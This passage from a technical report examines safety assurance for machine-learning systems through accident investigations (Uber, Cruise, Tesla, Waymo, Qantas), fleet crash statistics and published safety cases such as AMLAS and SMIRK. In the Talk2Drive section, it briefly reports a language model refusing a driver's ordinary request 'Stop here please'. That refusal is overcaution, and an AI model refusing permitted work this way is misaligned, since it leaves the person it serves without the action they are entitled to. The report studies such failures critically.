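| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
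| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from the typical goal of its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the class changed, the system discarded the earlier positions and was left with a single one, from which it could not calculate speed or direction. The sensors located Herzberg for over five seconds, but the system never combined those positions to work out that she was crossing.

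The software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and let it increase by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. Under those limits, the car needs about 42 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, a distance it covers in 2.1 seconds at that speed. A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact would have left just enough room to stop. The system detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

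Uber's engineers had also not planned for people crossing the road outside marked crossings, and the system assigned such pedestrians no goal. It could still predict that they would cross, but only if it continuously classified them as pedestrians, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

When the system recognised the emergency, it suppressed braking for one second without alerting the operator. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the software was designed to brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. It no longer could, so the system sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact.

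Uber had also arranged for Volvo's automatic braking to switch off whenever the Uber system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road while distracted by a mobile phone. The operator had looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. The investigators also blamed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, which they attributed to an inadequate safety culture.

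The accident involved two of the four properties, robustness and predictability. The system kept changing its label for a person with a bicycle and did not treat the changes as a warning, although a simple monitor could have counted them. The other technical causes were design decisions unrelated to machine learning: discarding the earlier positions, ignoring people outside crossings, delaying the brakes and disabling Volvo's system. Either a better classifier or a correction to any one of several ordinary rules might have saved Herzberg.

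Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times before the accident. If few of those trips included a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk at night, they provide little evidence of how the system would handle one. According to Fortune (2019), Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. This is evidence that Uber fixed the known failure, but replaying one accident cannot show how the new software handles other pedestrians.

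### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It then moved off with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the timeline from a law firm's report and a technical analysis by the consultancy Exponent.

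The pedestrian first crossed the Cruise car's lane, which took 2.6 seconds. The car accelerated by 8 mph during that time because a learned model predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. The prediction was correct, but Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Oncoming traffic then forced her to stop in the Nissan's lane. The system's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for that possibility.

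After the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the Cruise system tracked her only intermittently. She entered the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before it struck her. Immediate braking would have avoided contact, but the system did not send a braking command until 0.25 seconds before impact. Its collision detector then misclassified the frontal impact as a side impact. The car began to pull over about a twentieth of a second after stopping, before any remote assistant could intervene. It stopped again because a wheel was slipping, although a side camera showed the pedestrian's legs throughout.

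Exponent concluded that the car could not have predicted the accident (Carrier Management, 2024). Koopman replies that a person stranded in traffic one lane away was itself a warning. The two positions are partly compatible. Nobody could have forecast how the Nissan would throw the pedestrian, but a car could follow a rule to slow down near a stranded person without that forecast.

Exponent identified no hardware or software fault, so the harm came from a functional insufficiency, which ISO 21448 covers. The lost tracking concerns robustness, since a person on a bonnet or under a bumper looks very different from one who is walking. Predictability was also at issue, because when a pedestrian it had tracked for over 35 seconds disappeared, the system did not treat this as a sign that its model of the scene was wrong. But letting a car drive on after a collision without human confirmation was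 a design choice that Cruise would have faced with any perception software.

According to NHTSA, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles because the cars could pull over when they should stay still, for example after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* describes an earlier recall of software that could mispredict how articulated vehicles move.

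The company's handling of the information caused further damage. According to the law firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, more than 100 employees knew of the dragging before the company briefed officials the next day. Cruise's staff intended to disclose it by playing a full video, but connection problems disrupted playback in three meetings and nobody mentioned the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permit three weeks later.

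### Tesla's warnings in poor visibility

Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", or FSD, steers and brakes but leaves a human driver responsible. In 2021 Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It also introduced a degradation detection system, a runtime monitor that is meant to recognise when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras and warn the driver.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's FSD system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. In further crashes identified in Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla estimated that an updated monitor might have affected three of the nine crashes.

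These crashes show that any monitor relying on the same sensors as the component it protects can fail at the same time as that component. Glare can hide the vehicle ahead from the camera and also prevent the monitor from judging how much the camera is missing. The crashes involve both robustness and predictability, but they also involve a hardware decision (removing the radar) and a human factor (the time a driver needs to react).

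In March, NHTSA (2026) upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles, and in July it was still gathering evidence. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks Tesla for the delay between each reduction in visibility and the resulting alert, and for its definition of "regressions", a term Tesla often uses in internal documents about performance.

The nine crashes are not enough to calculate a failure rate. Tesla said that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes some went uncounted as a result. The July request covers monthly mileage by driving mode, but calculating a rate for fog would also require the miles driven in fog.

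### Waymo cars and stopped school buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to an interaction between two functions. An existing feature moves the car out of the way when it is blocking a bus or other priority vehicle. In August, a software release introduced a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the system sometimes classified the car as blocking the school bus, so the car drove on.

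| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | The August release reaches most of the fleet |
| 22 September | First known case, which Waymo finds through field monitoring |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to issue a fix outside its normal release schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | The fix reaches all affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall for 3,067 vehicles |

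Waymo reported 12 citations and no collisions. The case concerns predictability, because the behaviour was a regression after an update. The bus-related feature had not caused this behaviour before the release, so testing it with the old prediction method could not have revealed the problem. The recall report does not specify whether the new method was learned. Two pieces of hand-written software can interact in the same way, but engineers can trace the interaction more easily when they can read both.

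The Austin school district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after the software update, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes another in January 2026 with a different immediate cause. A Waymo car stopped correctly and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether it was facing a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. A count of passed school buses therefore includes both software and human errors, and fixing the software removes only some of them.

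On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the recall remedy was adequate. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents took place after Waymo said it had completed the fix. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (2026) reports 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, and Waymo's statement that it has received no school bus citation since March. Those months include the summer holidays, when few school buses run, so the lack of citations is weaker evidence than the length of the period suggests.

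Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reported that Waymo's chief safety officer said its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. Five human drivers also passed the bus in the January incident, but a comparison needs the number of times each group encountered a stopped bus. Even if human drivers did worse, a safety case that claims the car always waits for the bus would be false.

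### An aircraft with no learned component

A well-documented aviation accident shows how much an investigation can establish about written software. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth twice pitched nose-down without a command from the pilots. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau published its final report in 2011.

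One of the aircraft's three air data units had begun to send short spikes of false data, including false values for the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When a value jumped, the flight control computers ignored it and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. But if another spike was present when the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers could accept it as real. This happened, and the computers pushed the nose down to correct a steep angle that did not exist.

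This was a failure of robustness, since disturbed inputs produced a dangerous output. Investigators never established what triggered the spikes, but they could read the filter's rule and identify exactly which pattern it failed to handle. Airbus could then redesign the rule and test the new version against that pattern. When a neural network fails to detect a person, investigators can alter the recorded image and see what changes the output, but they have no comparable rule to read.

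The Australian investigators knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. One event in 28 million hours is a rate of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which would fall in the SIL 3 band. The flaw in the filter went undetected through a long and almost perfect service record because the pattern that triggered it was so rare.

### Crash rates across a fleet

Accident reports are a poor guide to overall safety because they leave out journeys without accidents, which fleet statistics include. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the company's cars with human drivers in a paper in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The comparison covers 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver in the car, up to January 2025.

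The researchers counted crashes involving Waymo cars regardless of who was at fault. They took the human benchmark from crash records for similar vehicles on similar roads in the same areas.

| Outcome | Reduction compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse | 85% | 39% to 99% |
| Crashes between vehicles at intersections, any reported injury | 96% | 87% to 99% |
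| Crashes between vehicles at intersections, airbag deployed | 91% | 76% to 98% |

Crashes that injured pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly rarer. None of the 11 crash types showed a significant increase. The interval for serious-injury crashes is wide because there were few of them, but even its lower end represents a substantial improvement.

The benchmark leaves out motorways, where human drivers crash less often per mile, and this addresses much of the objection that robotaxis drive on easier roads. Because of this matching, the result applies only to the kinds of road in the study. A later recall illustrates the danger of applying it to other roads. NHTSA states that Waymo's software could let a car enter a closed motorway construction zone and continue at speed. Weather is harder to match, because Waymo can suspend service in a storm while many human drivers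 still have to travel.

Differences in reporting could also distort the comparison. Waymo must report its crashes to NHTSA, while human drivers often don't report theirs to the police. NHTSA has estimated that police records miss 32% of injury crashes, and correcting for this raises the human rate by 47%. The correction has little effect on large reductions. Without it, a 96% reduction would be 94%.

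Insurance claims provide a partial check because they do not depend on police reports. In 2024 Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared claims over 25.3 million miles and found that Waymo's vehicles had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. Compared with people driving recent car models, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference. Waymo employees took part in both studies, but outsiders can check the crash reports that companies file with NHTSA.

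The evidence is weakest on severity. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death for a comparison with human drivers, and 56.7 million miles is only about a fifth of that distance. The reduction in serious injuries makes a reduction in deaths plausible, but the two reductions could differ if the rare failures of driverless cars were unusually severe.

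The miles also come from many versions of the software. Waymo was driving about two million miles a week in autumn 2025, according to NHTSA, so the release with the school bus fault covered roughly 18 million miles before the fix was complete. Even with no deaths over that distance, the test-count formula supports only an upper limit of about 17 deaths per 100 million miles, which is 15 times the human average. To use the older miles as evidence for a new release, a company has to argue that the changes did not make the driving worse.

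A fleet's average crash rate can also be good while one function fails. The school bus fault caused no collisions, so the crash rate for those weeks would be the same without it. The average also cannot show whether a car acted properly in a particular situation. When a Waymo car struck and injured a child near an elementary school in January 2026, NHTSA opened a separate investigation.

### Using field records in a safety case

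Developers can connect these records to a safety case by giving each claim a measurement taken in service and a limit at which someone must act. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, calls such measurements safety performance indicators. The warehouse robot's makers might use the following indicators.

| Claim | Measurement in service | Reason to act |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | An independent sensor registers a person within 5 metres while the network outputs "clear" | Any confirmed case |
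| Timing | Delay between image and braking | Any delay above half a second |
| Braking | Deceleration during each stop | A loaded robot slows at less than 2 metres per second squared |
| Operation | Changes to speed settings, lighting, packaging and work clothing | Any change that the tests did not cover |

Reviewers should also examine a random sample of the images that the network labelled "clear", because the network cannot log a person it has missed and the second sensor may miss the same person.

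Near misses are more frequent than injuries, so they give earlier warning. Suppose a fleet of robots normally has two unusually late stops a week, and has six in the week after an update. If nothing has changed and the events are independent, six or more would occur in about 1.7% of weeks. That is rare enough to justify an investigation, but a team that tracked 50 such indicators would get nearly one false alarm a week, so it has to look at the recordings before it blames the update.

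The quickest response to an incident is often to narrow the operating domain. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit and slowed but did not stop. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the company began restricting driving the same day at times and places with a high risk of flooding. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report in May. Restricting where and when the cars drive leaves the software unchanged, so earlier test results still apply to the remaining roads. It also depends on weather forecasts and maps, which become part of the safety case.

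A change to the software takes longer and creates new uncertainty. The robot's makers can replay stored encounters to look for regressions, then install the new version on a few robots before the rest. They also need to find out which part of the original safety argument was wrong, because the incident may have disproved an assumption about people or procedures, which retraining cannot fix. After the Tempe accident, for example, adding pictures of people with bicycles to the training data would not have fixed the braking delay or the operator's inattention.

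Field monitoring allows some failures to happen before anyone corrects them. Waymo took 38 days from the first known school bus case to the decision to issue a fix. If 100 warehouse robots ran continuously and each encountered people 20 times an hour, they would have about 1.8 million encounters in 38 days. A safety case that relies on monitoring must show that the risk is acceptable during that interval, or that someone will stop the robots sooner.

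## Safety cases written for learned components

A safety case has to combine test results, proofs, data audits and service records into one argument. Most published attempts to do this for learned components come from research projects, and outsiders can check the reasoning against the published numbers.

### The AMLAS method

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a six-stage method from the University of York, set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). Each stage ends with an argument pattern, a diagram of claims that developers complete with their own evidence. The patterns use Goal Structuring Notation, which breaks each claim into smaller claims until evidence can support them directly.

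| Stage | Work | Claim that the argument supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide which safety requirements fall on the learned component | The component meets those requirements in the defined environment |
| 2. Requirements | Turn them into measurable requirements on the model | The translation is valid and the model satisfies the result |
| 3. Data | Specify, collect and check the datasets | The data are sufficient |
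| 4. Learning | Train candidate models, test them and select one | The way the team developed the model was appropriate |
| 5. Verification | Test the model, or prove properties of it, independently of its developers | Each requirement holds on inputs absent from development |
| 6. Deployment | Integrate the model, test the whole system and monitor it | The requirements still hold in the system and during operation |

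Scoping depends on the rest of the system. If the warehouse robot also had a laser scanner that could stop it, the requirements on the camera network could be less strict. The second stage makes the requirements measurable. In one of York's examples, a car must identify pedestrians at a crossing in their correct position from 50 metres away. For the model, this means that the box it draws around each pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person. The requirements must cover both performance and robustness.

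In the third stage, developers write requirements for the relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance of the data. Three datasets are then assembled: one for development, one for the developers' own tests and one for verification. The developers never see the verification data. If they did, they could fix the individual failures it revealed without fixing the wider weakness. The people who collect the verification data look for realistic conditions in which the model might fail.

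The fourth stage produces a model and a log of design decisions. In the fifth stage, every requirement needs at least one test or formal proof.

The deployment argument has to show that the system stays safe when the model makes the errors its developers predict. In York's example, a pedestrian detector is right in only 80% of frames, so the system follows the majority result over several frames. If errors were independent, the majority over five frames would be right 94% of the time. The gain shrinks if one cause affects every frame, as with Pai's "No Entry" signs.

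Some important claims remain outside AMLAS. It takes the limit of acceptable risk as an input, and its first argument assumes that the system's engineers have allocated the safety requirements correctly. The verification pattern includes claims that the test platform is representative of the real one and that any formal model matches the trained network, but the guidance does not develop either claim further. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) also criticises AMLAS for requiring much manual work and for focusing more on development than on changes during operation.

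### A complete case for emergency braking

A group of Swedish companies and researchers applied AMLAS to SMIRK, an emergency braking system for a simulated car. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published the whole safety case, with the code and data, in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. They deliberately chose a very simple operating domain: a rural road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 kilometres per hour, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

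When SMIRK's radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network with about 7.5 million parameters examines the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a few written rules reject impossible cases, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. The car brakes only if the detection passes both checks.

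The hazard analysis found that SMIRK might miss a pedestrian or brake hard for something else, which the team calls ghost braking. The team considered a missed pedestrian more severe but easier to control, because the driver can still brake, whereas a driver has almost no chance to counteract ghost braking. This reasoning favours a system that rejects doubtful detections.

One requirement was that SMIRK identify pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy. Borg and colleagues took the 93% figure from an illustrative example in the AMLAS guidance and checked it in a feasibility analysis and in system tests. Their stated rationale does not connect the figure to an accident rate, and such tests can show that SMIRK reaches it but not that it is safe enough.

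The simulator offered eight human figures. Each appeared in 616 scenarios with different speeds, directions and distances, for 4,928 scenarios. Another 100 scenarios contained simple shapes such as cones and pyramids. The team divided the data by figure. The network learned from three adults in casual or business clothes, and the verification data contained three other figures: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. Engineers who had not helped to develop the network ran the verification on 208,884 images.

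| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With rejection of unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 metres | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 metres | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 metres | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses within 80 metres | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

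The detector alone produced too many false detections. With the second network, SMIRK met all four limits in the table, and the verifiers concluded that it satisfied every requirement. However, the written version of the last requirement allows such misses in only 1% of sequences, and SMIRK's 2.3% would exceed that limit.

The team also tested the whole system in 25 pedestrian scenarios, chosen from 2,430 possible combinations of values so that every pair of values was covered. SMIRK started braking in all 25 but hit the pedestrian in two. In one, someone ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car had slowed only from 16.00 to 15.99 metres per second at impact. Scenarios with simple shapes caused no ghost braking. Even if the 25 scenarios were a random sample of real encounters, the test-count formula would show with 95% confidence only that SMIRK fails to start braking in at most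 11% of them.

### Whom the filter rejected

SMIRK's second network is an autoencoder, which compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the image differs from those used in training. The autoencoder filtered out 307 false detections within 80 metres. Before filtering, roughly half of the false detections were real children whom the detector had outlined inaccurately. The autoencoder also rejected 2,762 images in which the detector had correctly found a pedestrian, all within 50 metres.

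By the published counts, the construction worker accounts for 92% of the additional misses. He was the only adult male in the verification data, and misses of adult males rose from 54 to 2,600. A likely reason is that none of the training figures wore work clothes. Misses of the woman rose from 74 to 87 and those of the child from 4,126 to 4,329, most of them at distances beyond 80 metres.

Each figure appears in about 29,000 of the images taken within 50 metres. With the filter on, SMIRK missed the construction worker in about 9% of that figure's images, which is above the 7% limit. The overall rate was only 3.2% because the filter rarely rejected the other two figures. Borg and colleagues describe children as the most troublesome group, but SMIRK missed the child in only 294 images within 80 metres.

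SMIRK also keeps rejecting an object after rejecting it once, so a single wrong rejection before braking starts can leave a pedestrian unprotected for the rest of the encounter. The filter is off below 10 metres, where the team found it unreliable, but by then a fast car can no longer stop in time.

Borg and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The simulated scenes hardly vary apart from moving clouds, so the network had very few examples of anything other than pedestrians. All pedestrians have the same radar signature, and all simple shapes share another, much simpler one. The team stipulates that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle. The project's industrial partners still worried about liability, and the project largely removed the record of which partner had contributed what. That record would help an assessor judge whether the people who checked the work were independent.

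### Safety cages and their condition

Borg and colleagues call SMIRK's filter and rules a safety cage, but the term usually has a narrower meaning. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) defines a safety cage as a component without AI monitoring one with AI. In normal operation, the AI component performs better than a simpler one could. The monitor blocks the AI component's output whenever it leaves a safe range.

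This arrangement lets engineers place the strictest requirements on the simple part. A monitor that compares one number with a limit is short enough to read, test at its boundaries and develop to a high safety integrity level. SMIRK's autoencoder lacks this advantage because it is also a neural network, trained on the same images as the detector.

Skoglund and colleagues state that this advantage depends on the monitor being able to intervene in every failure mode of the complex component. Otherwise, some safety requirements still apply to the complex component. For the warehouse robot, a simple monitor could meet this condition for a learned component that chooses the speed. The monitor would calculate the stopping distance at that speed and reduce the speed if the distance was too long.

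The condition fails when a camera network misses a person. "Clear" is a valid output, so no range check can reject it. To catch the error, a monitor would have to detect the person, which is the problem that led the designers to use a neural network. SMIRK's filter cannot catch the error either, because it runs only after the detector has found a pedestrian.

A laser scanner avoids this problem because it can stop the robot without recognising people. But the scanner then performs the safety function instead of the network, which moves the network from usage level A1 to C in TR 5469.

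### A battery estimator and what its cage leaves open

Skoglund and colleagues, from the Swedish research institute RISE, applied the pattern to an electric car's battery. Their learned component estimates the battery's state of charge from its voltage, current and temperature. If the estimate is too low, the car may keep charging a full battery. Overcharging can cause thermal runaway, in which the battery heats itself faster and faster. The most severe hazard in their analysis is gas escaping into the passenger compartment.

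They divided the assessment between two standards. ISO 26262 covers the vehicle function as a whole and all conventional parts, including the monitor, while ISO/PAS 8800 covers the trained model. The monitor uses voltage and temperature to block estimates that could lead to thermal runaway. Skoglund and colleagues then took the sensor faults listed in ISO 26262 and assigned each safety measure against them to the monitor or to the AI component. Three duties remained with the AI component:

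- during operation, it must allow the system to notice abnormal behaviour, such as an output that is stuck at a plausible value or oscillates;
- it must give the expected answers to test patterns, so that stuck and offset values become visible;
- it must respond properly to sensor values outside the valid range.

The experiments tested how sensitive the model was to faulty inputs. Each measurement consists of 64 bits. The researchers fixed one bit at 0 or 1 for an entire discharge cycle and compared the model's estimates with those from correct data. They did this for 62 of the 64 bit positions in each of the three inputs.

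Some faults have large effects because 11 of the bits form the exponent, which determines the size of a number. The model's software scales all inputs to lie between 0 and 1. If the scaled voltage is 0.4 and the 11th bit sticks at 1, the value becomes 1.6, which a range check would catch. But if the third bit sticks at 0, the value falls almost to zero, which is in the valid range, so the check would miss the fault.

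Faults in the voltage caused the largest errors in the estimates, followed by faults in the current and the temperature. The size of the disturbance in the data poorly predicted its effect. Bits fixed at 0 distorted the temperature data most but changed the estimates least. The effect also varied over the cycle. Fixing the 11th voltage bit at 1 affected the estimates only when the battery was below about 44% charge, so a test on a nearly full battery would have missed it.

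The study set no limit for acceptable error, so these results identify weaknesses but do not show whether the model passed or failed. The training data contained only six discharge cycles and no charging, although overcharging is the danger of most concern. Skoglund and colleagues expect the results to be informative about charging too. They left testing the monitor to future work. The monitor depends on two of the same quantities as the model, so a faulty voltage sensor could cause errors in both if they share it.

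### Redundant detection on driverless trains

Railway researchers have relied more on redundancy. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) examines low-speed driverless freight trains. Such a train must recognise an obstacle and determine whether it is on the train's own track. The proposed design uses three modules with two detection channels each, and a voter combines their results.

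The researchers estimated the error rate of individual channels statistically and then calculated the hazard rate of the whole design. Under their assumptions, the hazard rate was acceptable for some applications. This calculation does not amount to approval of the design, and they noted that approved standards for certifying autonomous trains did not yet exist.

The calculation depends on the channels failing independently, an assumption that failed for the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

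Another rail project, safe.trAIn, set out to build a safety argument for obstacle detection on a driverless regional train. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023) describes the project's plan to repeat verification and safety assessment as developers update the learned functions. It also states that the general problem of assuring the safety of a driverless train on open track remains unsolved.

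### Language models that control a car

Researchers have also tried to connect large language models to vehicle controls. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) appraises Talk2Drive, an open-source system in which a speech recogniser transcribes a driver's spoken request and a language model converts it into a command for the car.

The researchers spoke 30 requests to each of four models, ten each for motorways, intersections and parking. They measured how long the system took and how often its choice matched a simple set of keyword rules.

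| Model | Average time | Longest time | Agreement with keyword rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 seconds | 4.6 seconds | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 seconds | 4.5 seconds | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 seconds | 5.2 seconds | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 seconds (language model only) | 105 seconds | 63% |

At 100 kilometres per hour, a car travels 51 metres in the shortest average response time and almost 3 kilometres in 105 seconds. Newer models may respond faster, but a safety case needs a limit on the longest delay, which a low average does not provide.

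A model can agree with the keyword rules and still be wrong. For "Please speed up", the rules and all four models chose a change to the left lane. Individual failures are more informative. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist. In another case, the driver asked to slow down and move to the right lane, but the speech recogniser produced an empty text, and Claude Opus 4.5 still chose a change to the left lane. Thirty requests are too few to estimate how often such errors occur, and Feakins and colleagues present them only as proof that they can occur.

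Their safety argument is incomplete, as they acknowledge. It covers two causes of delayed steering, slow responses and a model that does not do what the driver intends. The measured delays contradict their claim about slow responses. For the second cause, they could not specify how a safety monitor would work.

A car manufacturer that buys access to a general-purpose model cannot complete the data and learning stages of AMLAS, because it controls neither the data nor the training. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, write that a supplier may update a model without notice. The safety case would then describe a model that the car no longer uses. A manufacturer could avoid this by running a fixed copy of an open-weight model in the car, but it would still not have controlled the training.

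### Where each case puts its weight

The four cases rely on different kinds of support, and each leaves at least one essential assumption without evidence.

| Case | Main support | Assumption without sufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|
| SMIRK | Test results, within a documented process | The limits are strict enough, and simulated scenes resemble real ones |
| Battery estimator | Architecture, with some fault tests | The monitor blocks every dangerous estimate |
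| Freight train | Architecture and a probability calculation | Channels fail independently |
| Talk2Drive | An incomplete argument with 30 requests per model | The supplier's model is suitable and stays the same |

SMIRK has by far the most test data, but the extra data does not support its weakest assumption. Another million simulated images would make the 3.2% estimate more precise, but would not show that 7% is an acceptable limit or that real pedestrians look like the simulated ones. The battery and train cases rely less on their learned components, and their unproven assumptions are easier to test. For example, engineers could inject faults that affect the battery's model and monitor at once, or count how often two train channels miss the same obstacle.

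None of the four ended with a certified product. They therefore show how researchers construct such arguments, but not what an assessor would accept.

### The risk of arguing for a conclusion

Critics object that safety cases invite confirmation bias because they start from the claim that a system is safe. People who have to support a claim tend to look for evidence in its favour and to interpret doubtful evidence generously. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) reports the related criticism that safety cases can give a false sense of assurance because they are very difficult to write adequately or review effectively.

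The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in flight, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had recently been completed. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded in 2009 that the safety case had missed the danger, and that those involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades.

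Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, attribute part of the problem to when the safety argument is written. In their experience, many car developers write it only after the design is complete and most of the evidence exists. The argument then tends to follow the available evidence instead of showing what is missing. For example, a team with 200,000 simulated images will readily write claims that those images can support.

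They propose developing the system and the argument together. The first version of the argument should be ready when the requirements are, the second after the initial design, and the third, with complete evidence, before the system enters service. If the warehouse robot's team had written the detection claim before collecting any images, it could have asked early what clothing visitors wear. Writing the argument early exposes gaps while the design is still easy to change, though it does not remove bias.

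A second reply is to include the objections in the safety case. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby call these objections defeaters in their Assurance 2.0 framework. Chen and colleagues write that developers must either answer each defeater or explicitly accept it as a remaining risk. The framework also requires developers to justify every step of the reasoning, such as replacing a broad claim with a more specific one. The aim is "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible new information would overturn the judgement.

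SMIRK's safety case compares overall results with fixed limits. A reviewer could have raised a defeater, namely the objection that the filter might reject pedestrians whose clothes differ from those in the training data. To answer it, the team would have had to calculate the miss rate within 50 metres separately for each figure, which would have revealed the construction worker's rate of about 9%. The team already had the necessary data and would not have needed another test.

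Defeaters help only if someone thinks of them. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* provides general ones that developers can adapt, and reports two workshops in which outside experts and defence officials looked for more. Chen and colleagues still regard confirmation bias and the practical handling of defeaters as unsolved problems in Assurance 2.0. Their remedy is for a team to consider six sources of trouble in every phase of development: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. This list makes it harder to forget a whole area, but a team that wants to finish can still fill in each entry with weak evidence.

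Practitioners already use some of these methods. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports interviews with 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases, which include safety cases. Their most common methods were peer review, searching for defeaters and comparison with checklists. They generally preferred qualitative judgement and had concerns about expressing confidence as a number. The interviews covered assurance cases in general, so they do not show which of robustness, predictability, explainability and data dependence engineers find hardest to argue.
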